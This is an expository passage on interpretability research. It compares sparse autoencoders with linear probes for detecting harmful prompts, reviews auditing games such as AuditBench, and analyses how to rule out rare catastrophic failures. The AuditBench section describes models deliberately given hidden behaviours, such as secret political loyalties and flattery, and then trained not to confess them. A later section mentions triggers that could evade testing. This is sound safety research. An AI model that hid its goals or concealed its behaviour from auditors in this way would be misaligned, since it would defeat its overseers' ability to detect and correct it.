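Part of the problem was that the autoencoders discarded information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, its performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in the same score, the probe would misrank about 40 to 50 of every 1,000 harmful–harmless pairs instead of about one. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether better autoencoders would fix this; harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts.

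The autoencoders helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts seemed to detect question marks. The researchers corrected the data before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoders' finer detail.

An independent study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods on many datasets and under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabeled training examples. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but the standard methods did better on average in every condition. Combining autoencoders with standard classifiers didn't consistently beat combining standard classifiers with each other. The researchers could also find dataset flaws without using an autoencoder, for instance by reading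 the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer autoencoders reconstructed activations better but didn't improve results on these tasks.

Finer methods have done better in some other tests. Smith and colleagues cite a study from Anthropic in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. That study used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites work in which switching off autoencoder features was the best way to stop a model writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when few labeled examples were available. Goodfire argues that most comparisons favour simple probes by using clear-cut tasks, good labels and test data much like the training data. This criticism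 is fair for many tests, but Smith and colleagues used unfamiliar prompts, and the independent study included bad labels.

A larger limitation of these comparisons is that the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A linear probe needs labeled examples of harmful intent, so it can't discover a problem that nobody has thought to label. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might have an advantage when the problem is unknown.

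### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. The researchers measure a tool's usefulness by how much more often the investigator succeeds with it than without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) traces the approach to work by Marks and colleagues in 2025, among others.

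In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, with a weaker and a stronger method, making 56 models in all. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

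| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

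The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Some tools that used internals helped on the easier targets. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in an average of 46.9% of attempts with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. One of the two best tools was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. But the average gain was close to zero for models that had the same weaker training and had learned from example conversations. On harder targets, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent less successful.

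These results depend on both how informative each tool was and how well the agent used it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A stronger investigator might therefore get more from the same internal evidence.

Finer methods add the least when a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in clinical decisions. The more often the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning, the more often an agent without access to the model's internals found it, with a correlation of 0.79. Internal evidence could therefore probably help most when the bias doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

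None of these audits shows how well the tools would find a behaviour that arose by accident. *Would this change your answer?* notes that results vary with how researchers plant the behaviour, as the results in *AuditBench* did, and that success may not carry over to behaviours that develop naturally.

### Monitoring and repair

Barez and colleagues still list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems. The comparisons suggest that it is often unnecessary for monitoring a known property. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B needs one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in the running state, plus an offset. If it ranks harmful prompts almost perfectly, a circuit showing how the model recognizes them would do little to improve monitoring. The circuit would become more useful if the probe started to fail, because it could help explain which kinds of prompt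 the probe gets wrong.

Repairing a model requires more detail because you can detect a fault without knowing what to change. For example, a probe might give a warning when Gao's weight-sparse model is about to close a long nested list incorrectly. Steering might make a second closing bracket more likely, but it could also add brackets where they don't belong. Someone who knows from the circuit that the model averages its "open bracket" signal can instead try to make the signal independent of length. They would also have to check what else uses the same channels to avoid causing new faults.

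*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites work by Marks and colleagues, who used circuits of autoencoder features to identify and remove bias from a classifier. They could use this detail without explaining the whole network, because someone repairing a known fault can begin with the parts that produce it.

### Ruling out a failure that occurs once in a billion runs

Someone trying to show that a model will almost never do something catastrophic can't begin with a known fault. Suppose the failure occurs in one run in a billion. A service that handles a billion requests a day would see it about once a day, but ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. If p is the failure rate and N is the number of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures is

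$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, N has to be about 3/p. The table assumes that each run costs one cent.

| Aim | Runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of seeing the failure | 0.7 billion | $7 million |
| A 95% chance of seeing the failure | 3 billion | $30 million |
| A typical error of 10% in the estimated rate | 100 billion | $1 billion |

If a model ran three billion times without a failure, developers could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a billion. But this holds only for inputs like those in the test. The rate could be higher if an attacker searched for an input that triggers the failure, or if the trigger were something like a date after the tests. Developers would also have to run the tests again after changing the model, unless they had another reason to think the change was harmless.

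An internal explanation could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate. Suppose researchers discover that the failure requires three signals inside the model to be present at once, and that each is present in one run in 1,000. If the signals are independent, the failure rate is 0.001³, or one in a billion. With only 400,000 runs, researchers could measure how often each signal occurs with a typical error of about 5%.

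The explanation would have to include evidence that the signals occur independently. Suppose instead that the second signal appears in one run in 100 when the first is present, and the third in one run in 100 when both of the others are. The failure is then 100 times as common, at one run in 10 million, and a test of 400,000 runs would still have a 96% chance of missing it. Researchers would need to know what produces the signals and whether anything makes them occur together, which requires understanding the circuit as well as the three directions.

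A single signal can be just as hard to extrapolate. Suppose the failure happens when an internal score exceeds 6, and the score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of exceeding 6 is about one in a billion. A million runs would measure the mean and standard deviation very accurately, but they would include almost no scores from the far end of the curve, where the shape might differ from a bell curve. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive that shape precisely from the weights, because even a small error matters there. If the standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the failure would be about 25 times as common.

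Even a perfect account of one way the failure can happen wouldn't rule out others. If an explanation covers 99.9% of runs and implies nothing about the rest, the failure could occur in any of the remaining 0.1%, which is a million times the one-in-a-billion rate. Researchers who judge explanations by average accuracy have little reason to close this gap. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score, replacing a uniform one-in-a-billion risk with a correct prediction of the single failure in a billion runs gains only about 31 bits. If describing the trigger took 40 bits, including the description would lower the score, even though it might be the only part a safety team needed.

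Coverage can be nearly complete without describing everything the network does. Suppose a catastrophic action requires a score above 10, and researchers can prove that the parts they understand never contribute more than 4. They need to show only that the remaining parts can't add more than 6. If the weights guarantee a limit of 5, researchers can leave those parts unexplained. But if the proof has to assume that many small effects all push in the same direction, the best limit available might be 50, and the researchers must then find out how those effects combine.
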